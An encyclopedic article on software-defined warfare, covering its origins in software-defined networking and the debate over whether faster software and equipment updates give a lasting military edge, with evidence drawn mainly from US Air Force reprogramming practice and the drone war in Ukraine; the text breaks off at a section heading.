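# Software-defined warfare: military capability updated through code

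## What software-defined warfare means and where the idea came from

Software-defined warfare is fighting with forces whose capability changes mainly through software updates, while the hardware stays largely the same. For example, an aircraft that fails to recognise a new enemy radar on Monday may recognise it on Tuesday because a technician loaded a new file overnight. American defence writers brought the term into wide use in the early 2020s. They took it from computer networking, where it has a fairly exact meaning. Military writers use it more loosely, and some of the argument over the idea comes from people using the term to mean different things.

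Software already controls much of what modern military equipment does. Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023), in *Software-defined Defence*, a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, estimated that the F-35 fighter carries about 14 times as much avionics code as the older F-22. An update can change how a radio or jammer transmits, how a drone works out its position, which objects a sensor identifies as targets, how an AI model classifies data, and how command software passes information between units. It cannot give a drone a longer range or a heavier payload, replace spent ammunition, or build more drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted $50 billion to scale up production of autonomous and robotic systems.

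Software can't always be updated separately from hardware, because new code often needs new hardware to run on. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study from the research institute RAND, listed hardware upgrades among the US Air Force's needs for reprogramming its systems faster. Soare and colleagues found that most advanced defence software sits inside custom-built equipment, so adding a function means modifying the equipment too. Updates that need only new code are much faster. Soare and colleagues estimate that software can add a function in weeks or months, while military hardware takes about a decade to achieve something similar, and that mid-life upgrades usually come 12 to 16 years after a system enters service.

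### One update cycle, step by step

The update cycle is the time from noticing a problem in the field to having a working change in use across the force. The cycle usually starts with a failure, such as a drone losing its link or a missile missing its target. The cause is either a previously unknown software fault or a new countermeasure, meaning anything the opponent does to make a weapon or tactic less effective. The unit sends back its sensor recordings, and specialists find the cause, write a change, and test that it fixes the problem without breaking something else. They then send out the change, crews load it, and everyone watches whether it works. The opponent also watches and adapts, so a successful change tends to lead to the next failure.

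Armed forces have run such cycles for decades in electronic warfare, which means using radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's equipment, and defending against the same. During the Cold War a cycle could take weeks to months, according to Breaking Defense (2025), because a newly detected signal had to be sent back to a laboratory and the fix sent out again. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's combat aircraft, describes four steps: detect a threat's emissions, analyse their effect, reprogram the data files, and field the changes. Testing and the review afterwards are implied but not listed as steps.

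Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) gives a detailed public account of the process at the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which writes these updates for more than 70 Air Force systems. The wing updates Mission Data Files, which contain known threats and the countermeasures to them, in different formats for different kinds of aircraft. The Air Force had been updating its F-15s and B-52s every three months. The wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, wanted to update them within three hours of a pilot meeting a new threat anywhere in the world.

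Koslov also described a unit that tried a fast cycle at Red Flag, a large Air Force exercise. Older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from their files and "lost" several aircraft. Intelligence staff sent the data to the wing's base in Florida, and experts there returned a new file before the next mission. But nobody in the unit knew it had arrived, so the pilots flew without it and lost again. The next day they loaded the file first and did not suffer the same losses.

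Other steps also had bottlenecks. The data could run to terabytes, and in 2023 Koslov said there was no way to move that much back from front-line units quickly enough. The Air Force's own inspection teams also could not check whether an F-35's electronic warfare equipment was ready for use, which makes it hard to know what an update has done. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*, Koslov reported after an exercise that more than half of the wing's systems were near or under the three-hour mark, and he attributed most of the improvement to better procedures. This is a commander's account of his own unit's internal exercise, with no enemy interfering, but it is a large change from a quarterly schedule.

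Three hours may still be too slow. Vedula and colleagues concluded that against the most advanced threats, aircraft would have to be reprogrammed within seconds to minutes, so onboard software would have to generate the response during the flight. Koslov called that technology "pretty far away" in 2023. Updating a Mission Data File also changes only the system's data about threats, not the program that uses the data. Rewriting the program or retraining an AI model takes more work and testing, so the three-hour figure for threat files is a poor guide to how fast a force could change its flight software.

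### Where "software-defined" comes from

In the 1990s, radio engineers were using "software-defined" to describe radios in which a processor does work that fixed circuits used to do, so that new code can give the same radio a new signal format. In 1997 the Pentagon began the Joint Tactical Radio System, which was to supply hundreds of thousands of these radios. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found significant delays and cost increases. MITRE's *JTRS* (2020), a caustic retrospective from a nonprofit that advises the US government, said the program had taken 15 years and $6 billion and produced "little more than a large invoice". It blamed the attempt to build one device that would do everything. The promise of equipment that changes through code is therefore about 25 years older than the phrase "software-defined warfare", and the main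 difficulty in that first attempt was building the equipment.

The present meaning of "software-defined" comes from computer networks. A network switch determines where traffic should go and forwards it there. In older networks, every device did both using closed software from its manufacturer, and administrators configured the devices one at a time. *The Road to SDN*, a history by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, gives software-defined networking two defining features. Such a network separates the control plane, which determines where traffic goes, from the data plane, which forwards it. It also uses a single control program to direct many devices through a standard interface. The devices can then be simple and general. The same switch can act as a router, a firewall or something in between, depending on the rules it receives.

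Software-defined networking was attractive in practice because it made large networks easier to run. *The First 10 Years of Software Defined Networking* (Shein, 2018) reports the networking pioneer Nick McKeown's account of work by Martin Casado, a doctoral student at Stanford University. According to McKeown, Casado showed that if control was moved out of the switches, one processor could replace 2,000 and about 10 people could run a network that had needed 200.

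By this definition, a system can be full of software without being software-defined. *Building Programmable Wireless Networks* (2013) points out that networks had always run on software, but only the vendors' own developers could write or update it. A fighter jet full of code that only its manufacturer can change is in much the same position.

### From the data centre to the armed forces

Mulchandani and Shanahan (2022) applied the idea to armed forces in *Software-Defined Warfare*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper treats the US military as a badly designed computer system and proposes redesigning it along the lines of a modern data centre. Nand Mulchandani was the CIA's chief technology officer and a former software entrepreneur. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, had been the first director of the Pentagon's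 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

The paper's main example of the old design is the aircraft carrier, which it compares to a mainframe, the single large computer of an earlier age. The only way to add capacity is to buy another one, and if it fails, everything that depends on it stops. Data centres avoided these problems by spreading the work over many small, identical machines that engineers replace when they break. The military equivalent would be a massive number of cheap, disposable "endpoints", such as drones, that commanders can concentrate or spread out as needed. The paper compares a $10 million missile with a $10 billion carrier to argue that big platforms have become poor value. The comparison somewhat overstates the missile's advantage, since the paper also says that a carrier's escorts make it extremely hard to sink.

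Common interfaces would connect the endpoints. An application programming interface, or API, is a documented set of commands that one program uses to request data or an action from another. Mulchandani and Shanahan want to add such interfaces even to old weapons, so that they can receive instructions and send back reports on their status and supplies. The Pentagon would own the interfaces, which would make it harder for any one supplier to use access to the Pentagon's data as leverage.

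The endpoints would then take updates over the air, as phones do. The paper imagines one operating system for tanks, another for fighters and another for ships, each patched by its armed service. It predicts that an enemy would open a war by attacking unknown flaws in American software, so the speed of patching would decide how soon the affected weapons could fight again. Because the endpoints would store no data of their own, crews could wipe them and load a clean copy of the software. The paper complained in 2022 that staff still got data off an aircraft or drone by pulling out a hard drive and shipping it across the country.

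AI software may need to vary by region, a problem with no real counterpart in network switches. A type of drone once ran the same software everywhere. But an image-recognition model trained on the snowy or muddy fields of Eastern Europe may do poorly over the open water and scattered islands of the South China Sea. The same aircraft would therefore carry differently trained models in different theatres. Engineers would keep retraining them on new data from operations, so on this view the software is never finished.

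The CSIS paper accepts that many concepts in its analogy lack a perfect military equivalent. It argues that central control of every small decision would be too slow and that an endpoint would be useless if it lost its link, so each drone should fly, navigate and track objects by itself while higher-level software coordinates the group. It also says hardware and weapons remain "vitally important" because they carry out the software's decisions. The paper seems to give too little weight to two differences: network switches were already similar enough to be interchangeable, which fighters and ships are not, and a data centre can usually count on its connections. Quitugua (2025), a former Marine pilot who now works in network security, objects in *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* that a force built this way depends on working networks, which an enemy will attack first.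 The CSIS paper is a blueprint and reports no trial that would settle the matter.

### How the phrase spread, and what it now covers

The idea was circulating before the phrase caught on. Quitugua traces it to Project Maven, which brought machine learning into military targeting in 2017, and to officials at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center who were calling future war a "software problem" by 2020. The 2022 paper supplied an architecture and a slogan. It also argued that the side that adapts faster is likely to gain a significant advantage, a claim that Bryan Clark and colleagues at the Hudson Institute have developed at length.

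In February 2023 Soare and colleagues described "software-defined defence" as a principle for organising a whole force. Sensors would no longer be tied to particular weapons, or data to particular applications, and a network would connect them all as needed. The researchers looked at China, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that all five were only beginning to use modern software development methods.

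By March 2025 the phrase had reached official American policy. Federal Times' *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* quotes the defense secretary telling his department that software-defined warfare "is not a future construct". *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025), the final report of a commission at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, came out the same month. It defines the term as the continuous delivery of new, interoperable software into both old and future systems, for a "software-centric, hardware-enabled" way of fighting. Its recommendations mostly concern how the Pentagon buys and manages software. The commissioners included Shanahan and executives from Lockheed Martin, Helsing, Scale AI and other firms with an interest in selling such software, so the report's enthusiasm should be read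 with some care.

The widest version so far is Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Both men have directed the Pentagon's operational testing office, and their main worry is that updates now arrive faster than anyone can check them. They break software-defined warfare into six tenets:

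- Rapid adaptability: forces change weapons, training and tactics in hours, days or weeks. The example is the US Navy's update of its Aegis combat software on a ship at sea in 2024.
- AI-driven decision support: software sorts sensor and intelligence data and suggests courses of action to commanders.
- Digital twins and simulation: detailed software models of equipment and battles let staff try out ideas before using them.
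- Reprogrammable weapons: a drone moves from reconnaissance to electronic attack by loading different code, provided, one should add, that it already carries a suitable transmitter.
- Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems: drones and uncrewed vehicles operate with little human intervention.
- Cyber operations: attacks on networks and software count as a form of warfare in their own right.

Only rapid adaptability and reprogrammable weapons are clearly about updates. A force could have autonomous drones, or hack its enemy's networks, without changing its own code quickly. Feamster and colleagues note that marketing departments similarly attached the original term, "software-defined networking", to unrelated ideas.

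In the narrow sense, software-defined warfare means weapons that a force can improve by updating their software. In the broad sense, it means an entire force joined into one network that software coordinates. The Air Force's threat files are good evidence that the narrow kind exists and can be made faster, but much weaker evidence for the broad kind. The examples of the broad kind that Soare and colleagues collected are discouraging. At a NATO demonstration in 2019, German units whose systems could not exchange data used personal mobile phones to send reconnaissance reports. The F-22 and F-35 use incompatible data links, so a squadron that loads a new threat file in time for its next mission may still be unable to share what it detects with nearby aircraft.

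## The case that the side that adapts faster wins

*The Quick and the Dead* (Clark, Crone and Patt, March 2026) claims that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better weapons. Bryan Clark runs the Hudson Institute's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology, where Dan Patt is a senior fellow. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an episode of the electronic warfare podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark said the work began with the question of how Ukraine stopped the advance of Russia's much larger military and pushed it back. Clark thinks the main reason is that Ukraine changed its equipment and tactics faster than Russia did, while many analysts credit drones, software or AI.

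The argument is that technology spreads to everyone, so no country keeps a better weapon to itself for long, and opponents soon find a countermeasure to any single advantage. A lasting advantage therefore has to come from changing the force between engagements, faster than the enemy can respond.

Clark and colleagues write in their executive summary that the report demonstrates this "analytically". The summary contains no model, assumptions or numerical results, so its readers can judge the claim only by the reasoning and the Ukrainian example.

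### Why a better weapon stops being an advantage

Clark attributes the spread of technology to the commercial market. Precision weapons rely on digital radios, sensors, processors and satellite links, and the phone and computer industries sell versions of these to anyone. He cites Iran, which could still close the Strait of Hormuz after weeks of American strikes on thousands of targets. He also cites the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that attacked ships in the Red Sea. American forces first used up many expensive munitions against them, then learned to rely more on electronic warfare, guns and cheaper defences.

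*Compiling Advantage*, a 2024 Hudson memo by Lord, formerly the Pentagon's top procurement official, and Patt, has the most useful numbers on how quickly an advantage fades. It reports that the "efficiency rate" of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% six weeks later because Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. Radios in Ukraine last about three months before they need reprogramming or replacing. A new weapon typically reaches its peak only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

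Lord and Patt also compare Ukrainian drone units. Units with their own programmers, who can change the drones' software, have about 50% efficiency, while units that must send feedback to the manufacturer and wait for a change struggle to reach 20%. This is the closest the Hudson work comes to measuring the value of fast updates. But the memo doesn't define efficiency or explain how the units were chosen. Units with their own programmers may also have better pilots and more money, so some of the gap probably has other causes.

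Lord and Patt blame "unadaptable software" for Excalibur's lost advantage, but a shell that depends on satellite signals may need a different antenna or an extra sensor to get through heavy jamming. The figures are good evidence that an advantage can disappear in six weeks, but weaker evidence that new code would have restored it.

### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows why short-lived advantages would make the update cycle so important. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an edge lasts c weeks before the enemy counters it, and the next fix then takes u weeks to reach the force. The force has a working edge for this share of the time:

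c / (c + u)

If a force's edge lasts six weeks before the enemy counters it, and the next fix takes two weeks, the force has a working edge 75% of the time. If the fix takes 24 weeks, that falls to 20%. If the enemy gets faster and counters each edge in two weeks, even a two-week fix gives only 50%, and getting back to 75% would require a fix in under five days.

The result depends only on the ratio between the two times. Since c is roughly the enemy's update cycle, speed matters only relative to the enemy's. If both sides halve their times, neither gains. This fits Clark's account of the war, in which Ukraine adapted faster at first and Russia then began to keep up, which partly led to a stalemate.

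The formula assumes that engineers start work only after the old edge has failed, but a force that correctly guessed the countermeasure and prepared a fix in advance would have no gap. It also treats an edge as either on or off, while Excalibur's faded, and it leaves out how much the edge is worth and how many weapons have it.

The most serious omission in this argument is probably that losses accumulate. A software update cannot bring back ships, trained crews or territory that a force lost in a bad month. A side could have the advantage 75% of the time and still lose the war during the other 25%.

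### Railways and precision strike

Clark and colleagues call fast adaptation the next revolution in military affairs, meaning a change in technology and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought and who wins them. Precision strike is one of two earlier revolutions they contrast. The United States developed guided weapons and data networks that others lacked, and used them to great effect against Iraq in Operation Desert Storm in 1991. Its advantage shrank as other countries acquired similar weapons.

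Every major European power had railways and telegraph lines by the late nineteenth century, but Clark and colleagues argue that only Prussia built the organisation to exploit them in war. Its armies could gather faster than opponents could react, which helped it win the German Wars of Unification. Cloud computing, AI, digital manufacturing and cheap sensors are also available worldwide, so Clark and colleagues expect the next revolution in warfare to resemble the one that railways brought. They think the first military to build the infrastructure for using these technologies well will gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage".

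The comparison explains well why owning a technology isn't enough, but it gives less support to the idea of an insurmountable advantage. Prussia's neighbours studied its methods after their defeats, and by 1914 the other large continental armies also had detailed railway plans for mobilisation. Organisations are harder to copy than technologies, though, so the first mover could still gain a useful lead. *Fast Following* (Ryan, 2026) observes that military lessons now spread within weeks, while Western militaries remain slow to build the ability to copy and field what works.

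Clark's other historical example is the American Civil War. He argues that the Union used railways and telegraphs better than the Confederacy did. But he also says that the Union had many more of them, so the example doesn't show how much skill mattered apart from quantity.

### Adaptation in Contact

"Adaptation in Contact" is the authors' name for the way of fighting that they propose. It is a loop with three steps:

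1. Contact with the enemy and technical intelligence produce data.
2. Engineers and operators use the data to develop new tactics, software, system configurations and "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.
3. The force receives the changes, after checks that they work, before the enemy can react.

The loop resembles the Air Force's update cycle for threat files, but it extends well beyond software to changes in a force's radio emissions, hardware or doctrine. Clark and colleagues distinguish it from faster decisions during a battle. A brilliant decision helps the unit that made it, but an enemy countermeasure can undo the benefit at once. They want an institution that can keep producing changes and spreading them across the whole force.

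The name includes "contact" because engineers can learn which changes would trouble the enemy most only by dealing with an opponent who reacts. Clark says the contact needn't be combat. China already learns how the United States and its own neighbours respond from its "grey zone" operations, aggressive acts short of war. He wants the United States to seek out such interactions too. The United States could also use them to display systems or tactics it would never use in a war, in the hope that China would prepare for those instead.

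According to Clark, China built its forces to defeat the American way of fighting in Desert Storm, which relied on large-scale precision strikes guided by satellites. If the United States kept changing how it fought, Chinese leaders might lose confidence in their plans and decide against invading Taiwan. Clark and colleagues say the Pentagon could measure and control deterrence by making small moves and observing the response.

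The argument seems most speculative when it is applied to peacetime. When a drone loses its link in combat, its crew at least knows that something went wrong. In peacetime, China could hide its best systems and fake its reactions, as Clark recommends that the United States do, and the United States would then be learning quickly from bad data.

### Ukraine's naval drones

The main example in *The Quick and the Dead* is Ukraine's use of naval drones (uncrewed boats) against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Clark and colleagues describe teams of operators and engineers who used telemetry from each engagement to change the boats' hulls, payloads and autonomy. By changing the boats faster than the Russians could respond, a small Ukrainian force kept the fleet out of open water and destroyed many vessels inside defended ports. Clark and colleagues attribute Ukraine's advantage to a "primitive learning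 engine" that turned experience into better boats, rather than to any "wonder weapon".

This is a strong example of a weaker side winning through ingenuity, since Ukraine had almost no navy. It is less convincing as evidence for software-defined warfare, because a new hull or payload is a hardware change. The summary also gives no update times for either side, so it doesn't show how much faster Ukraine was. Ukrainian anti-ship missiles also hurt the fleet, sinking its flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022, and Turkey had closed its straits to both countries' warships, which made it hard for Russia to send replacements.

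Clark's remarks about Ukraine suggest a more modest conclusion than the report's. The summary says the faster side can "decisively defeat" a stronger one. On the podcast, Clark says the spread of technology makes decisive results hard to achieve and wars now tend to drag on without a clear military resolution. The two claims are compatible if fast adaptation is decisive only while the opponent stays slow. Russia was slow to respond at sea, but Clark says it has since learned to adapt.

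*Offset X Evolved* (2025), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that works on technology competition, predicts that a force able to improve overnight "will crush" one stuck in a multi-year procurement cycle. CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* makes the more measured claim that larger numbers help but are truly disruptive only when an army adapts from the bottom up. Hoagland's first-hand account, *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (2026), attributes Ukraine's rapid learning to the daily need to survive. An American military at peace has no such pressure, which makes the Ukrainian system harder to reproduce in Washington.

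In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz cites reports that American units fared poorly against Ukrainian drone units in a 2026 exercise in Germany. The result fits Clark's argument, but crews with years of combat experience might have won regardless of how quickly they updated their systems.

### From procurement advice to a theory of victory

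The Hudson argument began in 2022 with *Software Defines Tactics*, a handbook by Weiss and Patt for the people who manage Pentagon programs. They argued that future advantage was more likely to come from using robots and AI well and keeping tactics adaptable than from merely having the technology. Their main practical tool was the "software factory", meaning the tools and processes a program office uses to build and deliver its code. Unlike the CSIS paper of the same year, the handbook dealt with practical matters such as how an office should write its contracts.

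Lord and Patt went further in 2024, calling the ability to update software itself an emerging foundation of military advantage. They distinguish "fluid" software, which programmers can still change easily, from "frozen" software, which runs on a fixed set of hardware and is cut off from its source code. They cite the F-35's core software as an example of frozen software because planning, testing and delivering a new version can take years.

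Clark has also applied the idea to missiles. In *The Pentagon Must Build Weapons Differently to Mobilize for the Information Age*, Patt and Clark propose missiles that factories can mass-produce on demand and that can adapt to countermeasures. In *The Age of Adaptability*, Clark and Little (2025) complain that the United States has excellent weapons but very small stockpiles. So the Hudson position is that numbers matter, but that a large stockpile of weapons that nobody can change may be obsolete by the time a war uses it up.

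By 2026 Clark and colleagues had widened the argument from software to the whole force. They think three institutional barriers prevent American forces from adapting quickly.

The first is the gap between those who fight and those who equip them. Officials traditionally try to predict what the military will need years from now, write a formal requirement, and start a long development program. Clark would have them start with a problem that units face today and compare the available solutions. He says the old process made sense in the Cold War, when a new weapon took 20 years or more to build and the aim was to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Its many checks are also meant to prevent fraud, waste and the purchase of the wrong system, and a faster process would need another way to prevent them.

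Another barrier is the legal and organisational separation between military operations and intelligence. Signals that battlefield sensors collect may be highly classified, and reviewing them for release to engineers can take weeks. By then the enemy may have changed its equipment. Clark suggests using software to remove details that would reveal how the information was obtained, while keeping what engineers need.

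The last barrier is the budget. Officials must predict their needs about three years before a budget takes effect, and moving money to a new problem can take months. Clark says this is hard to fix because much of the process is written into law. He welcomes a recent change that lets officials who manage a group of programs move money between them without returning to Congress.

Lord and Patt describe a Pentagon accounting system that needed a software patch. Budget rules required different funds for upgrades and maintenance, so financial managers and lawyers had to work out which parts of the patch were which. The distinction meant nothing to the programmers, and it delayed the work.

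### The "digital rails"

Clark and colleagues want the Pentagon to build "digital rails" that would speed up adaptation as railways sped up the movement of Prussian troops. One part would carry raw data from operations and intelligence to engineers. Another would let them test changes in simulations against a difficult opponent. The third would be secure channels that could deliver approved updates to front-line units within hours.

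One proposal is to run several loops at different speeds, sharing only a few common services, instead of using one central system for everything. A drone unit then wouldn't have to wait for a process designed for submarines. Clark expects forces in each region to become more specialised, because Iran and China pose different threats in different terrain. A general-purpose force would keep common training and maintenance, and contractors might run many of the systems that change often.

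Clark emphasizes testing. He says new ideas will sit unused if they must wait for a physical test range. He wants more testing in simulation, and instruments on deployed units so that ordinary operations produce test data. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a trade journal's report of the same interview, he proposes spending on this infrastructure instead of on stockpiles of next-generation weapons.

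The rails would depend heavily on commercial data centres and software, where Clark thinks the United States leads China. He openly accepts that an enemy could then see those data centres as legitimate targets, as the Confederacy did with the railways that supplied Union armies. He wants a strict separation between the military and civilian versions of these technologies, partly so that civilian workers don't unknowingly take part in military operations.

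### Why AI alone would not be enough

Clark and colleagues argue that AI without this infrastructure "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks". Suppose that a fix in the earlier illustration takes 24 weeks, with four spent analysing the problem and designing a change, and 20 spent on approval, funding, testing and delivery. An AI system that did the first part instantly would cut the total to 20 weeks. If an edge lasts six weeks, the force would then have a working edge 23% of the time, up from 20%. Cutting the other 20 weeks to two, without AI, would raise the share to 50%.

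Lord and Patt add that AI tools, in turn, depend on frequent updates and fresh data to stay accurate. If a military can't deliver updates, its AI would therefore go out of date along with its other software.

The argument is convincing as long as AI speeds up only the thinking. But AI might also help with the bottlenecks themselves, for example by writing and testing code or removing secret details from intelligence reports, which would shorten much more of the cycle. Even very capable AI couldn't change a budget law or give an official the authority to approve an update, so some barriers would remain.

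### What would change in American procurement

Lord was also a member of the Atlantic Council commission, whose 2025 report makes nine recommendations to the Pentagon that draw on much of this thinking. Several address the same barriers. McNamara and colleagues would exempt all but the largest software programs from the military's joint process for approving requirements, and let software and hardware follow separate timetables. Programs could use any money Congress gave them for a piece of software to build, buy or maintain it, which would end disputes like the one over the accounting patch.

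The commission would also make commercial software the default and require officials to justify building their own. It wants better shared data for AI, common interfaces between systems, more software training, and 50 to 100 experienced software engineers in key posts. The Pentagon's test agency would provide digital testing facilities and explore letting established suppliers certify some of their own products. Many of the commissioners work for suppliers, so that last idea deserves caution.

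Approval to run software on military networks is a good test of whether such reforms are realistic. Lord and Patt report that this "authority to operate" can take months or years, and a program may have to repeat the process for each new system. Yet one official in the Pentagon's digital and AI office had completed more than 2,000 authorisations, typically in six weeks instead of the usual 12 months, while some officials at another Pentagon agency could approve only 12 systems a year. So at least part of the delay comes from how offices choose to work, and the Pentagon could reduce it without new laws.

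McNamara and colleagues also want programs to report how fast they deliver. The goals include updating software more than once a week, repairing critical faults in less than a day, and having fewer than 10% of changes cause disruption. These targets are demanding for weapons. A program that updated its software weekly with a 10% failure rate would cause about five disruptions a year, but the commission says the acceptable rate depends heavily on the type of system.

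The delivery targets also don't measure whether an update helped anyone fight. The threat file that nobody loaded at Red Flag would have counted as a prompt delivery. The commission does propose user satisfaction surveys and weekly contact between developers and users, which might catch such a failure. Clark's theory has to be judged by a harder measure, how long each change keeps working once the enemy has seen it.

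## The case that faster updates give no lasting edge

In Ukraine, a change to a weapon often stays effective for only a few weeks or months. Sceptics of software-defined warfare conclude that both sides have to update quickly and that neither gains a lasting advantage by doing so. They add that hardware and numbers still matter, and that updates depend on networks an enemy will attack.

### The CNAS study of drones in Ukraine

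The main sceptical text is *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers the war in Ukraine from February 2022 to August 2023. Pettyjohn worked mainly from research reports, press articles, and videos and photos on social media. She also held confidential interviews with American and NATO officials and with experts on the Russian and Ukrainian armies, but did no fieldwork in Ukraine. Because almost all the videos showed successful strikes, she used them to establish which drones attacked which targets, but not how often attacks succeeded.

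Pettyjohn found that Ukraine consistently out-innovated Russia in commercial technology and software, but that Russia quickly copied what worked. Ukraine pioneered attacks with FPV drones, which are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers using video from their cameras. Russia adopted them in time to use them against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. Both sides could buy the parts commercially. Ukraine had more trouble matching Russia's military drones, which rely on specifically military technology. So in this period specialised hardware was the hardest advantage to copy, which is some evidence against the idea that capability is moving into software.

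Pettyjohn argued that drones had not caused a revolution in military affairs, because most needed a human pilot, few belonged to a wider network, and their small size kept their effects local. She also argued that massed artillery still dominated the fighting and that constant innovation and copying had kept either side from gaining a decisive edge. She thought that more autonomous and better connected drones might bring a revolution later.

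### What has changed since 2023

Some of those reasons are now out of date. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz and two co-authors, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, reports that drones cause 75–85% of casualties in the frontline zone. Ukrainian drones also now strike targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. The CNAS study is best read as a history of the war's first 18 months.

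Pettyjohn's emphasis has also shifted. In The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn From Ukraine's Drone Revolution*, an interview from nearly three years into the war, she says small drones have "profoundly transformed close combat", although they complement heavier weapons rather than replace them. She also wants American forces to adapt their hardware and software faster. Her view fits much of Clark's practical advice, since a force may need fast updates just to keep up, even if they never put it ahead for long. A later CNAS report by Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, *Countering the Swarm*, warns that the United States faces a much more hostile world after decades of dominance in the air.

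CNAS has also published a far less sceptical view. Greg Grant and Eric Schmidt argue in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025) that drones have largely replaced tanks, mortars and even artillery. Schmidt, a former head of Google, discloses that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine.

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, makes the fullest argument that a military revolution is under way. By his definition, a revolution occurs when new technology makes established doctrines unreliable, and he thinks huge numbers of cheap precision weapons have done this. Armies that gather troops for an attack now lose many of them before they reach the enemy, and controlling the sky with fighter jets no longer protects soldiers from low-flying drones.

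Zagorodnyuk says that railways and the telegraph do not count as a revolution because they changed logistics and command but left battlefield doctrine largely intact. Clark and colleagues agree that a revolution is happening now, but they use railways as their model for it. Zagorodnyuk also thinks the current changes favour defence, at least for now. Warfare could therefore change completely without giving either side a lasting edge, so the disagreement over what counts as a revolution matters less than it seems.

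Molloy's conclusion in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* is close to Zagorodnyuk's. She argues that the pace of drone development is a "structural shift" in how countries generate military capability, and will outlast this war. She interviewed 38 people for the Australian Army's research centre, including Ukrainian fighters and drone developers and Australian officials. Her interviews are good evidence of how quickly changes happen but weaker evidence of how much they matter, since many of the interviewees build or fly drones.

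### How long an edge lasts

Published figures for the speed of the contest measure different things. Some give the time between changes. A British defence ministry official, cited in an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, said new drone capabilities appear every two to three weeks. Molloy reports that major modifications to long-range strike drones took four to six weeks between 2024 and 2026, with smaller changes in between. One Ukrainian unit told Pettyjohn that it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission, because drones kept longer would probably need modifying again.

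Ukrainians told Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, during his visit in October 2025 that a new technique for getting strikes past Russian air defences could be out of date a week or two after it worked. Ryan reports this in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*.

Whole weapons tend to stay effective longer than techniques. Aviation Week's 2026 article *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a Ukrainian long-range drone that apparently surprised Russian defences in late 2024. Its effectiveness then fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery.

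Russia's jet-powered attack drones had a similar history in 2026. Their speed threatened the cheap layer of Ukraine's air defence, which keeps the whole system affordable (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*). In late September, Ukraine was stopping 55% of them (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). By early December, the Ukrainian General Staff was reporting 77.4% (Muchitsch, 2026, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*). If the two figures count the same thing, Ukraine halved the share of drones getting through in about ten weeks.

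Even at the Hudson Institute, Fried (2025) doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are developing so fast (*The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*).

Fibre-optic drones show why no single figure describes how fast rivals copy each other. These drones trail a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and says that Ukrainians copied it a week later. But one of her interviewees said his company had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, so Ukraine wasn't starting from nothing. Ukraine began large-scale production of the cable only in 2024–2025. When Ryan visited in October 2025, 19 months after the first documented use, Russia still led in developing and using these drones.

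Ukraine copied the invention in a week but was still behind in using it a year and a half later. One likely reason for Russia's wider lead in drones, according to Ryan, is that it builds a limited number of standard models, while Ukraine has dozens if not hundreds. Having so many designs makes it easy for Ukraine to experiment but complicates training, supply and mass production.

In *Winning Time*, Honcharuk (2026) gives the best reply to the argument that the enemy will copy any advantage. Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, advised the first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones. He accepts that every advantage expires and that a slower side can compensate with numbers, as Russia does. But until the enemy's answer works, the faster side gets more out of each fight. Speed therefore lets a country achieve more with the same resources, though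 how long it can keep fighting still depends on numbers. He notes that the drone branch has about 2.5% of Ukraine's military personnel and caused roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. That is impressive, but a branch with many specialists and good equipment might do well even with slower updates.

Software may also be harder to copy than hardware, which is a good reason to think a software lead could last longer. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that an enemy can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes its AI software much harder to reverse engineer. Russia could still write its own version or find a countermeasure that requires no knowledge of the code.

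### Hardware and numbers

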